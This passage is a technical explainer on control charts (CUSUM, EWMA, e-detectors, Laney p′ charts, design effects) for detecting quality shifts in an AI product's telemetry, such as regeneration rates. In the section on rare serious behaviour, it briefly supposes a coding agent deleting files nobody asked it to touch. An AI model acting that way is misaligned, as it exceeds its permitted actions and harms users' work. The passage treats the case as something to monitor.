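The CUSUM chart takes about 10 days to detect a one-sigma shift (one standard error) and the Shewhart chart about 44, even though the CUSUM chart raises fewer false alarms. In a more detailed table from JMP, a statistics software package, the Shewhart chart is faster for shifts above about 2.5 standard errors, but only by about a day.

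That small advantage can matter when a release has broken something badly, so many practitioners run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM chart together. The combination produces more false alarms than either chart alone, and its in-control ARL could be as low as about 200. A single EWMA chart with λ = 0.4 is a compromise.

After shipping a fix, a team can make the CUSUM chart more sensitive by restarting both sums at h/2 instead of zero. If the fix failed and the rate is still one standard error too high, the chart will signal after 6.4 days on average instead of 10.4. The in-control ARL falls only from 465 to 430.

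If the data are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known, no method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM for the same in-control ARL. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) reviews the proofs. When the in-control ARL, γ, is large, the shortest possible delay grows roughly as log(γ)/I, where I measures how different the two distributions are. For normal data that shift by δ standard errors, I = δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about log(10)/0.5 = 4.6 days to the detection of a shift of one standard error, and about 18 days for a shift half that size.

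An ARL is only an average, and individual runs vary widely. A Shewhart chart with an in-control ARL of 370 still has a 24% chance of a false alarm in its first 100 days.

### Run rules

Some analysts try to make a Shewhart chart more sensitive by adding rules about patterns of points. The best-known set comes from a 1956 handbook by Western Electric, the manufacturing company. In addition to any point outside the 3σ limits, an analyst investigates when any of these occurs on one side of the center line:

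- two out of three points in a row are more than 2σ away
- four out of five points in a row are more than 1σ away
- eight points in a row fall on that side

In the invented series, the four-out-of-five rule signals on day 18, the same day as the CUSUM chart. But each extra rule gives ordinary variation another way to set off an alarm. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987) introduced a method for calculating this effect exactly. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) reports that the full Western Electric set lowers the in-control ARL from 370.4 to 94.75, though 91.75 is also commonly given. A daily chart would then raise a false alarm about every three months instead of once a year.

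A CUSUM chart is a better way than run rules to gain sensitivity, because it detects small shifts quickly without raising the false-alarm rate. Run rules are more useful in Phase I, when the analyst is studying past data and a pattern may suggest what went wrong.

The same problem arises when a company watches many charts at once. Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

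### Limits from a short baseline

So far the baseline has been exactly 5%. In practice the analyst estimates it from a limited number of days, and any error in the estimate affects every later point.

If the baseline is the average of 16 days, its standard error is σ/√16, or 0.25σ, so about one baseline in three will be wrong by at least that much. A baseline that is 0.25σ too low has the same effect as a process that is 0.25σ too high. According to JMP's table, a shift of that size cuts the CUSUM chart's ARL from 465 to 139, so the analyst would get more than three times as many false alarms as planned. The Shewhart chart's ARL falls only from 370 to 281. The effect on the CUSUM chart is larger because it adds up the same error every day. With 64 days of data, an error of 0.25σ or more would occur only about 5% of the time.

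An estimate of σ from the spread of past data can also be wrong. In a simulation of a typical Phase I study, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* found that the estimate was more than 10% too low about one time in ten. When σ is estimated 10% too low, limits meant to be at 3σ are really at 2.7σ, and the ARL of a Shewhart chart falls from 370 to about 144.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, show that estimation error substantially affects a CUSUM chart even with 1,000 past observations. They also found that adjusting the limits to make the ARL right on average, over all the baselines an analyst might have drawn, makes short ARLs more common. A few baselines produce extremely long runs that pull the average up, so the adjustment lowers the limits for every baseline.

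They instead choose limits that give at least the desired ARL with a set probability, such as 90%. Their method is a bootstrap, which uses resampling to estimate how much a result would vary:

1. Estimate the baseline from the past data and calculate the limit it implies.
2. Draw many artificial datasets from that estimate, and calculate a new baseline from each.
3. For each new baseline, work out how far its implied limit is from the limit it would really need, treating the original estimate as the truth.
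4. Widen the original limit enough to cover 90% of those errors.

In the textbook chapter's example, with 100 past observations, the method raised the multiplier L of an EWMA chart from 2.938 to 3.384, and the chart then detected a one-sigma shift at the ninth observation. This is weak evidence for the chapter's claim that the wider limits delay detection only slightly, because the estimated mean and standard deviation both happened to be too low, which put the adjusted upper limit below the one that the true values would have given. Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations are better evidence that the added delay is modest.

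More recently, Wu and Apley (2026) applied the bootstrap to charts for predictive models in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*. They monitor a model's score vector, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to fit each new observation better. The average score stays near zero as long as the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. They track the score vector with an EWMA chart that handles several variables at once.

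An earlier version of this method trained the model on one part of the data and set the limit with the rest. For a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the second part had to contain far more than 1,000 observations. Wu and Apley use all the data for both purposes. An outer bootstrap loop represents uncertainty about the trained model, and an inner loop represents variation in future data. The simplest version greatly underestimated how much the chart would vary, so they added a correction. The corrected method controls false alarms much more accurately than splitting the data, especially with small samples. But it needs the true outcome for each prediction and access to the model's gradients, so it would not work directly on a regeneration rate.

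### Guarantees under weaker assumptions

The run lengths above depend on the data being independent and roughly normal. Newer methods guarantee a false-alarm rate without assuming a particular distribution. One of them is the e-detector, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define as a non-negative running score M with the following property. While the process is in control, for any rule that stops the chart at some time τ:

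E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

Suppose the analyst stops when M first reaches 465. M is then at least 465, so the expected stopping time is also at least 465. The threshold therefore guarantees an ARL of at least 465 without simulations or tables.

An analyst can build such a score from imaginary bets. Every morning the analyst adds one dollar to a pot and bets the whole pot that the regeneration rate has risen above 5%. The day's result multiplies the pot by 1 + b(x − 0.05), where x is the day's rate and b is the size of the bet. If b is between 0 and 20, the pot can't become negative. As long as each day's expected rate, given all earlier days, is at most 5%, the bets make no profit on average, so the expected pot after n days is at most n dollars.

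Shin and colleagues tested a more refined version on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores. They assumed only that no game had a margin of more than 80 points and that the average margin was initially −1 or lower, without requiring games to be independent or have equal variance. With a guaranteed ARL of at least 1,000 games, the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

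A test that makes weak assumptions can take much longer to detect a shift. With the simple bet above, even at b = 20, a day at 5.22% multiplies the pot by only 1.044, so one dollar would take about 145 days to grow to 465. An ordinary CUSUM chart detects the same shift in about ten days. The bet is slow because it has to remain fair even if the daily rate swings between 0% and 100%.

The analyst can regain most of the speed by making a much smaller bet on each response and multiplying the day's 10,000 results. One dollar would then grow to $465 in about 12 days. But the guarantee now requires that no response has more than a 5% chance of regeneration, given the responses before it. A user who keeps clicking the regenerate button would break that assumption.

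Conformal test martingales work without a known baseline. The analyst ranks each new observation among all those so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that any order was equally likely, these numbers are independent and uniformly distributed. The analyst starts with a notional dollar and bets against that pattern, at odds that would be fair if it held. If the data are exchangeable, the chance that the dollar ever grows to 20 is at most 5%, however long the chart runs. This is a stronger guarantee than a long ARL, and it could suit an alarm that automatically withdraws a release.

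The bets usually lose money while nothing is wrong. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), which uses these methods to decide when to retrain a model, notes that it may then take a long time to win back the lost capital and detect a change. A CUSUM version, described in *Testing randomness* (2019), instead signals when the capital has grown by a set factor since any earlier point. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) confirmed its false-alarm guarantee but gave only a basic analysis of how quickly it detects changes.

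Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that the standard methods can be slow to detect a change. With the original version, the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, so a chart that has run for two years before a change may react much more slowly than a new one. With the versions that guarantee an ARL of γ, the delay can grow with √γ. They propose starting a new bet at every time step and combining the results, so that the delay grows with log(γ), as it does for CUSUM with known distributions. In one simulation with the original kind of guarantee, their method detected the latest changes about 350 times faster.

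These results describe changes that follow a long stable period. If a fault begins shortly after the chart starts, faulty days soon outnumber normal ones, and new observations no longer have unusual ranks. A CUSUM chart with a fixed baseline would keep accumulating evidence of the fault.

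## How large a failure must be before it shows

The charts in the previous section track a product's overall rate, but many faults reach only some of its users. One bad server can spoil every answer it handles while the other servers work normally. The normal answers then dilute the failure in the overall rate.

Suppose a fault affects a share f of all responses and raises the regeneration rate among them by d. The other responses stay at the baseline p. The new overall rate is:

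(1 − f)p + f(p + d) = p + fd

The overall rate therefore rises by f × d. A severe fault that reaches few users can look the same on the chart as a mild one that reaches many.

This section's example assumes that a fault raises regeneration from 5% to 10% among the affected responses, so d is 5 percentage points. The two shares in the table, 0.8% and 16%, come from a routing fault at Anthropic in 2025. In its worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

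| Share of responses affected | Rise in the overall rate | In standard errors, at 10,000 responses a day | In standard errors, at 1,000,000 responses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.04 points | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 16% | 0.8 points | 3.7 | 37 |

Even at 10,000 responses a day, a Shewhart chart would detect the larger fault on the first day about three times in four.

The smaller fault adds four regenerations a day to the usual 500 at that volume. The CUSUM chart from the last section would take about 210 days on average to signal, and it produces a false alarm every 465 days even without a fault, so in practice the fault is invisible. At a million responses a day, the same chart would need four or five days. That estimate assumes sampling error is the only source of variation. Real daily rates also vary for other reasons, and more traffic doesn't reduce that variation.

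To make a fault stand out by three standard errors in a single day, a product needs this many responses:

n = 9p(1 − p) / (fd)²

For the 0.8% fault, n is about 2.7 million. Because the formula squares fd, detecting a fault that reaches half as many users takes four times the traffic.

The rise d is also a rise in the proxy, and it is smaller than the underlying rise in bad responses. With the sensitivity of 0.6 and specificity of 0.97 used earlier, bad responses among the affected users would have to rise by almost 9 percentage points to raise regenerations by 5.

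### Splitting the data

A company usually knows which server, model version and app handled each response, so it can chart each group separately. Suppose the 8,000 affected responses in a million all came from one server group. The standard error for a group of that size is 0.24 points, so the 5-point rise is about 20 standard errors, compared with 1.8 on the overall chart. If a split isolates the affected responses perfectly, it multiplies the shift, measured in standard errors, by 1/√f, where f is the fraction of responses affected. Here that is a factor of about 11.

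Splitting helps the smaller product too. At 10,000 responses a day, the faulty group has only 80, and its expected regenerations rise from four to eight. A three-sigma chart signals at ten or more, which would happen on about 28% of days, so detection takes three or four days instead of most of a year. Counts this small are not close to normally distributed, so the chart would also raise a false alarm about every 150 days rather than every 370.

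The analyst also has to split the data by a factor that affects how often the fault occurs. If the company split its million responses into ten equal groups by country and the fault affected every country alike, each country's rate would rise by only 0.6 standard errors, so the fault would be harder to see than on the overall chart.

It's hard to know in advance how to divide traffic among charts. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three product changes that each affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users' symptoms depended on when they used the agent and which features they used. Separate charts for each type of hardware probably wouldn't have isolated any of the three changes.

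Splitting data very finely can leave too little in each group to detect failures reliably. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, calculated how well any detector could perform on Bitcoin-OTC, a trading network where the median trader has received two ratings. Against dishonest traders who behave well most of the time, a detector that sees only two ratings per trader can reach an F1 score of at most 0.451, even if it knows exactly how often honest and dishonest traders get good ratings. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real cases caught, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Butt's own method reached about 95% of the limit for such traders, so a better algorithm could have improved the score only slightly. A company that charted every customer separately would face the same kind of limit for customers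 who rarely use the product.

### False alarms on many charts

Suppose the company keeps 200 daily charts, one for each combination of server group, version and feature that it cares about. With three-sigma limits, each chart has a 0.27% chance of a false signal each day. Over 30 days:

200 × 30 × 0.0027 ≈ 16 false signals

If the charts also catch two real faults that month, the engineers receive about 18 alarms, and only one in nine is real. They would get at least one false alarm on about two days in five.

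The share of alarms that are real depends on how often faults occur as well as on the charts. If the company had only one fault in six months, the same charts would produce almost a hundred false alarms for that one fault. Engineers who investigate that many false alarms will probably stop taking alarms seriously.

Companies have run far more charts than this. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues mention in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* that the chemical company DuPont ran more than 100,000 CUSUM charts daily. If each chart had the in-control ARL of 465 from the last section and plotted one point a day, together they would produce about 215 false alarms a day.

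### Reducing false alarms

Most ways to get fewer false alarms from 200 charts also slow detection. The table assumes independent, normally distributed daily rates and a fault that raises the rate in one of 200 equal segments by three standard errors.

| Rule | False signals in 30 days | Average days to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limits on all 200 charts | 16 | 2 |
| Limits at 4.35 sigma | 0.1 | 11 |
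| False discovery rate of 10% each day | 3 | 3 |
| Only 11 higher-level charts, three-sigma limits | 0.9 | 100 |
| Same segment signals two days in a row | 0.02 | 6 |
| A second proxy is also high or low that day | 0.4 | 2.4 |

With limits at 4.35 standard errors, the 200 charts together raise false alarms about as often as one ordinary chart. These wider limits don't delay detection of a fault of 20 standard errors, but they increase the average delay for a shift of two standard errors from 6 days to 107.

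Making false alarms rarer slows CUSUM charts much less, because their detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the in-control ARL. Halme and Koivunen (2026) confirmed this relationship by simulation in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. Making each chart's false alarms 200 times rarer adds less than three days to the delay for a chart designed to detect a shift of two standard errors, and about eleven days for one designed to detect a shift of one standard error.

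**False discovery rate control.** Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, limit the expected share of false alarms across many CUSUM charts at each point in time:

1. For each chart, calculate the probability that an in-control chart would be at least this high today. This is its p-value.
2. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most (i/N)q, where q is the permitted false discovery rate.
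4. Signal on the i charts with the smallest p-values.

With 200 charts and q at 10%, the procedure flags a single faulty segment only if its p-value is at most 0.0005, which corresponds to a shift of about 3.5 standard errors on a Shewhart chart. If ten segments are faulty at once, it can flag all ten as long as the weakest signal has a p-value of at most 0.005, or about 2.8 standard errors. The procedure therefore works best when a fault affects several segments.

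Gandy and Lau also don't reset a chart after it signals. The chart keeps signaling until its sum falls back below the threshold, and they cap the sum so that it can fall promptly once the fault ends. In their illustration, a fault lasted from time 20 to time 60. The capped chart signaled from 33 to 66, while the uncapped chart kept signaling until 86. An engineer could use a capped chart to see when a fix had worked.

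In simulations of 100 charts, the procedure kept the false discovery rate below the 5% target. But the simulated streams moved into a faulty state much more often than they recovered, so most were soon faulty, unlike those of a product with two faults in a month. On a day when nothing is wrong, every alarm is false, and the procedure can only make such alarms rare. With the target, q, set at 10%, it would raise a false alarm on about three of 30 normal days. If it also caught the month's two real faults, about three alarms in five would be false, despite the 10% target.

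*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that this problem is general. Even if nothing ever changes, a procedure with a finite ARL will eventually raise an alarm, and every chart it flags in that first alarm will be a false discovery. Its worst-case false discovery rate is therefore 100%.

They instead limit the error divided by the expected monitoring time. A team that plans to monitor for 100 days and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over that period would set the limit at 0.1/100 = 0.001 per day. This also guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 days for the whole set of charts. Their method combines e-detectors, the betting scores described in the last section, with the same sorting idea. With 200 charts at this limit, a single faulty segment's score must reach 200,000 to trigger an alarm, while ten equally faulty segments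 need only 20,000 each.

**Hierarchical charts.** Dandapanthula and Ramdas also found that methods that only detect a change somewhere can signal sooner than methods that must identify which streams changed. This suggests monitoring a few broad charts and checking the detailed ones after a broad chart signals. The company could keep one overall chart and one chart for each of ten hardware types, with 20 segments per type. Together, those 11 charts would produce about one false alarm a month.

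This works well for the fault that affects 8,000 of a million responses if all 8,000 fall within one hardware type that handles 100,000. That hardware type's chart rises by 0.4 points, or 5.8 standard errors, and almost certainly signals on the first day. Engineers then have 20 detailed charts to check instead of 200. But the broad charts also dilute faults. The weaker fault in the table moves its own segment's chart by three standard errors, but it moves its hardware chart by only 0.67 standard errors and takes about 100 days to detect there.

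Broad charts are better at detecting faults that affect everyone slightly. If a new system prompt raised all 200 segments by 0.3 standard errors, very few segment charts would signal, but the overall rate would rise by 0.3 × √200 = 4.2 of its own standard errors. A company needs both kinds of chart, and it should run some detailed charts continuously, with wide limits, to catch severe local faults.

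To confirm a signal, engineers can wait for the same segment to signal again the next day. Chance rarely produces two such days in a row, but a fault that shifts the metric by three standard errors crosses the limit on only half of days, so the average wait rises from two days to six. Waiting also does little to screen out lasting but harmless causes, such as a large new customer with unusual habits.

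Under the rule in the last row of the table, an alarm counts only if a second proxy, such as the correction rate, is at least two standard errors from its baseline in the same direction on the same day. This removes about 98% of false alarms if the two proxies are independent. But the same annoyed users may both regenerate and correct, which makes the second signal weaker evidence. The rule also misses faults that affect only one proxy. For example, an agent that responds too slowly may cause many interruptions and no corrections.

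### Rare but serious behavior

Some failures matter even when extremely rare, such as a coding agent deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. Each case may deserve its own investigation, and a chart can show whether they are becoming more common. Suppose this happens in 1 of every 100,000 responses and the rate doubles.

A daily proportion is a poor way to detect a doubling of the event rate. At 100,000 responses a day, the company expects one event a day, and the three-sigma limit is four. The chart signals only when there are at least five events in a day, which takes 19 days on average after the rate has doubled. At 10,000 responses a day, nine days in ten have no events.

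An analyst can count the responses between one event and the next instead of counting events per day. Hospitals use this method, called a g-chart. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* plots a year of anesthetic cases, 97.5% of which met a standard, as both a monthly-style proportion and a count of cases between failures. Only the second chart made the trends visible. It gains a point with every failure and does not restart each month.

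A single short gap is weak evidence, though. If the limit allows one false alarm per 370 events, the chart signals only when two events come within about 270 responses of each other. After the event rate doubles, the chart takes an average of 185 events to signal. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes a version that measures the total gap over several events. Measuring four events at a time reduces the average to about 44 events with the same false-alarm rate.

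The Bernoulli CUSUM needs fewer than 20. It updates after every response:

Bₜ = max(0, Bₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − r)

Here Xₜ is 1 if the event occurs in response t and 0 if it doesn't. For a rise from p₀ to p₁, Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, gives this starting value for r:

r = −log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] / log[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))]

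In the example, r is 0.0000144. Each event adds almost 1 to the sum, and about 69,000 responses without an event cancel that increase. The sum grows only if events occur more often than about once per 69,000 responses on average. Saccucci and colleagues show that a CUSUM of the gaps between events signals at exactly the same points as this chart if the two have matching settings and starting values.

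Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, calculated the delay for a doubled rate. With an average of 100 events between false alarms, the best design signals after 7.8 events on average. This chart has a head start, meaning that its sum begins halfway to the limit. A chart that starts from zero, with almost the same settings, needs about 13 events, which is more realistic for a rise that occurs after a long quiet period. Bourke shows that the results carry over to the Bernoulli CUSUM for baseline rates up to about 0.5%. For a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000, they give these times:

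| Responses a day | Time to detect, with head start | Time to detect, from zero | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 39 days | 66 days | 1,000 days |
| 100,000 | 3.9 days | 6.6 days | 100 days |
| 1,000,000 | 9 hours | 16 hours | 10 days |

At a million responses a day, one false alarm every ten days may be too many. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 12 events, or 14 hours at that volume.

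Individual detection delays vary a lot. Crowder designed a chart for an electronic part with a baseline failure rate of 0.5%. After a rise to 1%, the median delay was 881 parts, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were 172 and 3,500. The delay for rare events depends mainly on the number of events, so at 100,000 responses a day the same design would detect the example's rise within about four days half the time and take more than 17 days one time in twenty.

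Estimating the baseline rate takes longer than detecting the rise. An estimate from 100 events has a standard error of about 10%, and collecting that many takes 100 days at 100,000 responses a day.

These calculations also assume that someone can recognize every event. Suppose a classifier catches all the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other responses. If the true rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000 responses, the flags rise from about 101 to 102 per 100,000. Even at a million responses a day, this is a shift of 0.3 standard errors. People would have to check the flags and chart only the confirmed cases, which means reading about 100 conversations for every 100,000 responses.

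Repeated events from one source can also cause false alarms. If one user provoked the same behavior six times in quick succession, Bourke's chart would signal even if it had been at zero. Weaker dependence also makes false alarms more frequent. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated that for a Bernoulli CUSUM with a baseline of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of just 0.05 between consecutive items cut the average run between false alarms from about 50,800 items to 33,900. Counting each user at most once a day would remove the most obvious repeats.

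## Allowing for correlated data and excess variation

The control limits so far assume that every response has the same chance of leading to a regeneration, regardless of earlier responses. In real telemetry, daily rates usually vary more than the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) predicts, and high days tend to cluster. Both problems make ordinary limits too narrow.

### Why interactions are not independent

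A dissatisfied user can regenerate the same answer several times. Some people also regenerate out of habit while others never do, so two responses to the same person are more alike in whether they get regenerated than two responses to different people.

This matters most when a few users send much of the traffic. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production workloads, found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests over 48 hours. Changes in the top clients' activity largely explained the changes in the whole workload. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) examined 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models, and found that most models get most of their traffic from relatively few users. Some of these users are probably automated applications, so a bug in one customer's program could move a model's overall rate.

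Use also varies by time of day, day of the week and time of year. Traffic on that platform was highest on weekdays, in the afternoon and evening UTC. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) reports that students used Syntea, a university learning assistant, most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that schoolwork messages to ChatGPT in the United States peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and stay above 180 million a week in summer. They also climb on Sunday evenings. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that questions typically peaked before exams and dropped during the autumn break.

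These figures describe the volume of use, which can change without affecting a rate. But the mix of users and tasks changes too, and that can shift the rate. Suppose people regenerate 4% of responses about work and 6% of all others. If work falls from half of all responses on weekdays to 40% at the weekend, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.2%, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

Other events affect many users at once. An outage makes thousands of people retry within minutes. A widely shared post claiming that a model has got worse may lead people to complain about mistakes they would otherwise have ignored.

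### The large-sample trap

With a million responses a day and a 5% regeneration rate, the standard error is 0.022 percentage points and the three-sigma limits are ±0.065 points. The weekend rise of 0.2 points is therefore nine standard errors above the baseline, and the chart would signal every Saturday and Sunday. At 10,000 responses a day, the same rise is less than one standard error and nobody would notice it.

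Overdispersion is more variation between periods than independent events with a constant rate would produce. It becomes a bigger problem as a product grows, because more data reduces the sampling error but not the excess variation. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* (2023) describes a circuit-board factory that inspected 200,000 to 400,000 strips a day. On an ordinary p-chart, 23 of 25 days were outside the limits, but a thorough analysis of the process found no assignable causes.

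Milder overdispersion also causes many false alarms. In *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity*, Weiß (2023) simulated EWMA charts for small counts. The chart limits gave an in-control ARL of about 370 when the variance equaled the mean. With the same mean but a variance two-thirds larger, the ARL fell to about 90.

The analyst should remove predictable cycles first, for example by comparing each Saturday with past Saturdays. This leaves less data for each baseline, since eight weeks contain only eight Saturdays. If the days are otherwise independent, a baseline from eight days has a standard error of 0.35σ, compared with 0.13σ for one from all 56 days. Errors as large as 0.35σ produce many false alarms on a CUSUM chart. If the weekdays look alike, one baseline for weekdays and another for weekends is a good compromise.

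School terms are harder to handle, because a year of data contains only one summer holiday. A company can chart conversations about schoolwork separately, so that the students' departure in June reduces the volume on one chart instead of shifting the rates on all of them.

### Laney's p′ chart

After removing the cycles, the analyst still has to allow for unpredictable variation. Laney writes in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)* that engineers at Western Electric already knew about overdispersion in the 1950s. They switched to an individuals chart, which sets its limits from the differences between successive points. But those limits ignore the sample size, so a day with few responses gets the same limits as a busy one. Laney's p′ chart measures the extra variation and adjusts for sample size.

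*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* provides data for a worked example: the share of emergency patients in England's National Health Service whom hospitals saw within four hours, over 20 weeks with about 280,000 patients each. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the overall proportion, p̄. Here it is 95.29%.
2. Calculate the ordinary standard error for each week, σᵢ = √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ). It is about 0.04 points.
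3. Convert each week's proportion to a z-score, zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/σᵢ. Week 1 was at 95.03%, so its z-score is −6.5. Week 2 was at 95.45%, for a z-score of 4.0.
4. Find the moving ranges, which are the absolute differences between successive z-scores. The first is 10.5, and the average of all 19 is 12.0.
5. Divide the average by 1.128, the average moving range of independent normal data with a standard deviation of 1. This gives σ_z = 10.6.
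6. Set the limits at p̄ ± 3σᵢσ_z.

The ordinary limits lie about 0.12 points above and below the average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. Laney's limits lie about 1.28 points above and below it, and every week falls inside. If σ_z is close to 1, the two charts are nearly the same.

The wider limits also mean that some of the extra traffic does little to improve detection. If σ_z is 4 for the product with a million responses a day, the daily rate varies as much as it would with 62,500 independent responses. In the last section, a CUSUM chart took four or five days to detect a fault that affected 0.8% of responses. With σ_z at 4, the same chart would take about 45 days.

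The method assumes that the baseline period was normal. Minitab's *Interpret the key results for Laney P' Chart* warns that out-of-control points can distort the limits. Suppose a 30-day baseline for this product contained five separate one-day outages, each of which raised regenerations by one percentage point. Each outage creates two large moving ranges, one when the rate rises and one when it falls. Together, these ranges raise σ_z from 4 to about 16 and move the upper limit from 5.26% to about 6.26%, so the chart would not flag a sixth outage at 6%.

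Some software automatically drops extreme moving ranges, usually those above 3.27 times the average. That would remove the effect of a single outage on the limits. Five outages raise the average so much that none of the moving ranges exceeds that cutoff.

A p′ chart also needs a long baseline, because it has to estimate σ_z as well as the average. In simulations without overdispersion, *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* found that an ordinary p-chart needed about 1,000 baseline samples before its in-control ARL was close to the intended value for most users, and a p′ chart needed about 5,000. Collecting 5,000 samples would take almost 14 years at one point a day. Collecting them hourly would take about seven months, but the points would be more strongly correlated.

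The study also found that Laney's limits were sometimes too wide. This may be partly because its simulations drew the true rate from a uniform distribution. That distribution has no extreme values, so few points would cross a three-sigma limit.

Changes in sample size cause another problem because Laney's chart multiplies the whole standard error by σ_z, which is correct only if the extra variation shrinks in larger samples. If traffic fell from a million responses to 250,000 on a holiday, Laney's limits would widen from 0.26 points to 0.52. But if the extra variation comes from changes in the true rate that are just as large on quiet days, the limits should widen only to about 0.29. Adding the two variances, p(1 − p)/n + τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the true rate, avoids this error. *Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation* (Goedhart and Woodall,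 2021) proposes a method for cases where both the true rate and the sample size vary.

### Repeated users and the design effect

The p′ chart measures extra variation but does not explain it. Some of this variation arises because the same people appear many times in the data. Menssen, Dammann and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data*, describe the same problem in medicine, where repeated observations of one patient tend to be alike.

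Suppose each user receives m responses a day, and any two responses to the same user have a correlation of r. Each response has variance v = p(1 − p). The variance of one user's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv[1 + (m − 1)r]

Without the correlation, the variance would be mv. The correlation multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)r, a factor called the design effect. If different users are independent, the variance of the overall rate increases by the same factor.

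With 20 responses per user and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The true standard error is therefore √2.9 ≈ 1.7 times the one from the ordinary formula, and a million responses carry as much information as 345,000 independent ones. Limits set at three ordinary standard errors are only 1.76 true standard errors from the center line, so about 8% of days would fall outside them even if the AI's behavior had not changed.

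Heavy users make this much worse. Suppose that out of every 100 users, 99 receive 10 responses each and one receives 1,010. The average is still 20, but when users receive different numbers of responses, the correct average for the formula is the one weighted by responses, Σm²/Σm, which is 515. With the same r, the design effect is about 52. If the heavy user is a business with thousands of customers of its own, r may be much lower for its traffic. It is safest to chart the largest customers separately.

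The design effect treats each day's users as a new sample. If the same people used the product the same amount every day, lasting differences between them would affect every day equally and would not make the daily rate vary. The formula therefore overstates the variation between days for a product with many regular users.

An analyst can record once a day whether each active user regenerated any responses. But the number who did depends on how much people use the product. If each response has an independent 5% chance of being regenerated, a user who receives 10 responses in a day has a 40% chance of regenerating at least one, and a user who receives 20 has a 64% chance. A popular new feature could therefore raise the number without any loss of quality.

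Another option is to calculate each user's regeneration rate and average those rates. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the users' rates divided by the square root of the number of users. This average gives light users as much weight as heavy users, so a fault that mostly affects heavy users would be harder to detect.

**Resampling by user.** To keep the ordinary overall rate, the analyst can estimate its standard error with a bootstrap:

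1. From a day with U users, draw U users at random with replacement.
2. Keep all the responses of each user drawn, and include them twice if the user was drawn twice.
3. Calculate the overall regeneration rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

The method keeps each user's responses together, so it allows for their correlation without an estimate of r. It also handles unequal numbers of responses per user, but it works poorly if one or two users dominate the traffic. It doesn't capture the variation caused by outages and news stories, because all the users in the sample come from the same day. Measuring how much such events move the rate requires data from many days.

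### Autocorrelation

Autocorrelation is dependence between successive points. It can arise because the same users return the next day, or because a news story takes several days to fade. The simplest model is a first-order autoregressive process:

xₜ − μ = φ(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

Here μ is the long-run average, φ is the correlation between one day and the next, and εₜ is new, independent variation. If φ is 0.5 and today's rate is 0.2 points above average, the best forecast for tomorrow is 0.1 points above average. The variance of x is σ_ε²/(1 − φ²), so its standard deviation, σ, is larger than σ_ε, the standard deviation of the new variation alone.

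Positive autocorrelation keeps neighboring days close together, so moving ranges underestimate the standard deviation. If successive days have correlation φ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − φ), and the moving-range estimate is σ√(1 − φ) instead of σ. When φ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.71σ, so limits meant to be at three standard deviations are at 2.1. About 3.4% of points from an unchanged process then fall outside the limits, instead of 0.27%. On a daily chart, that is about one false alarm a month instead of one a year. Laney's chart has the same weakness because σ_z also comes from moving ranges.

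Maragah and Woodall, in *The effect of autocorrelation on the retrospective X-chart*, confirmed by simulation that positive autocorrelation increases false alarms on charts of this kind. They also found that negative autocorrelation, where a high point tends to precede a low one, can make the limits so wide that real shifts go unnoticed.

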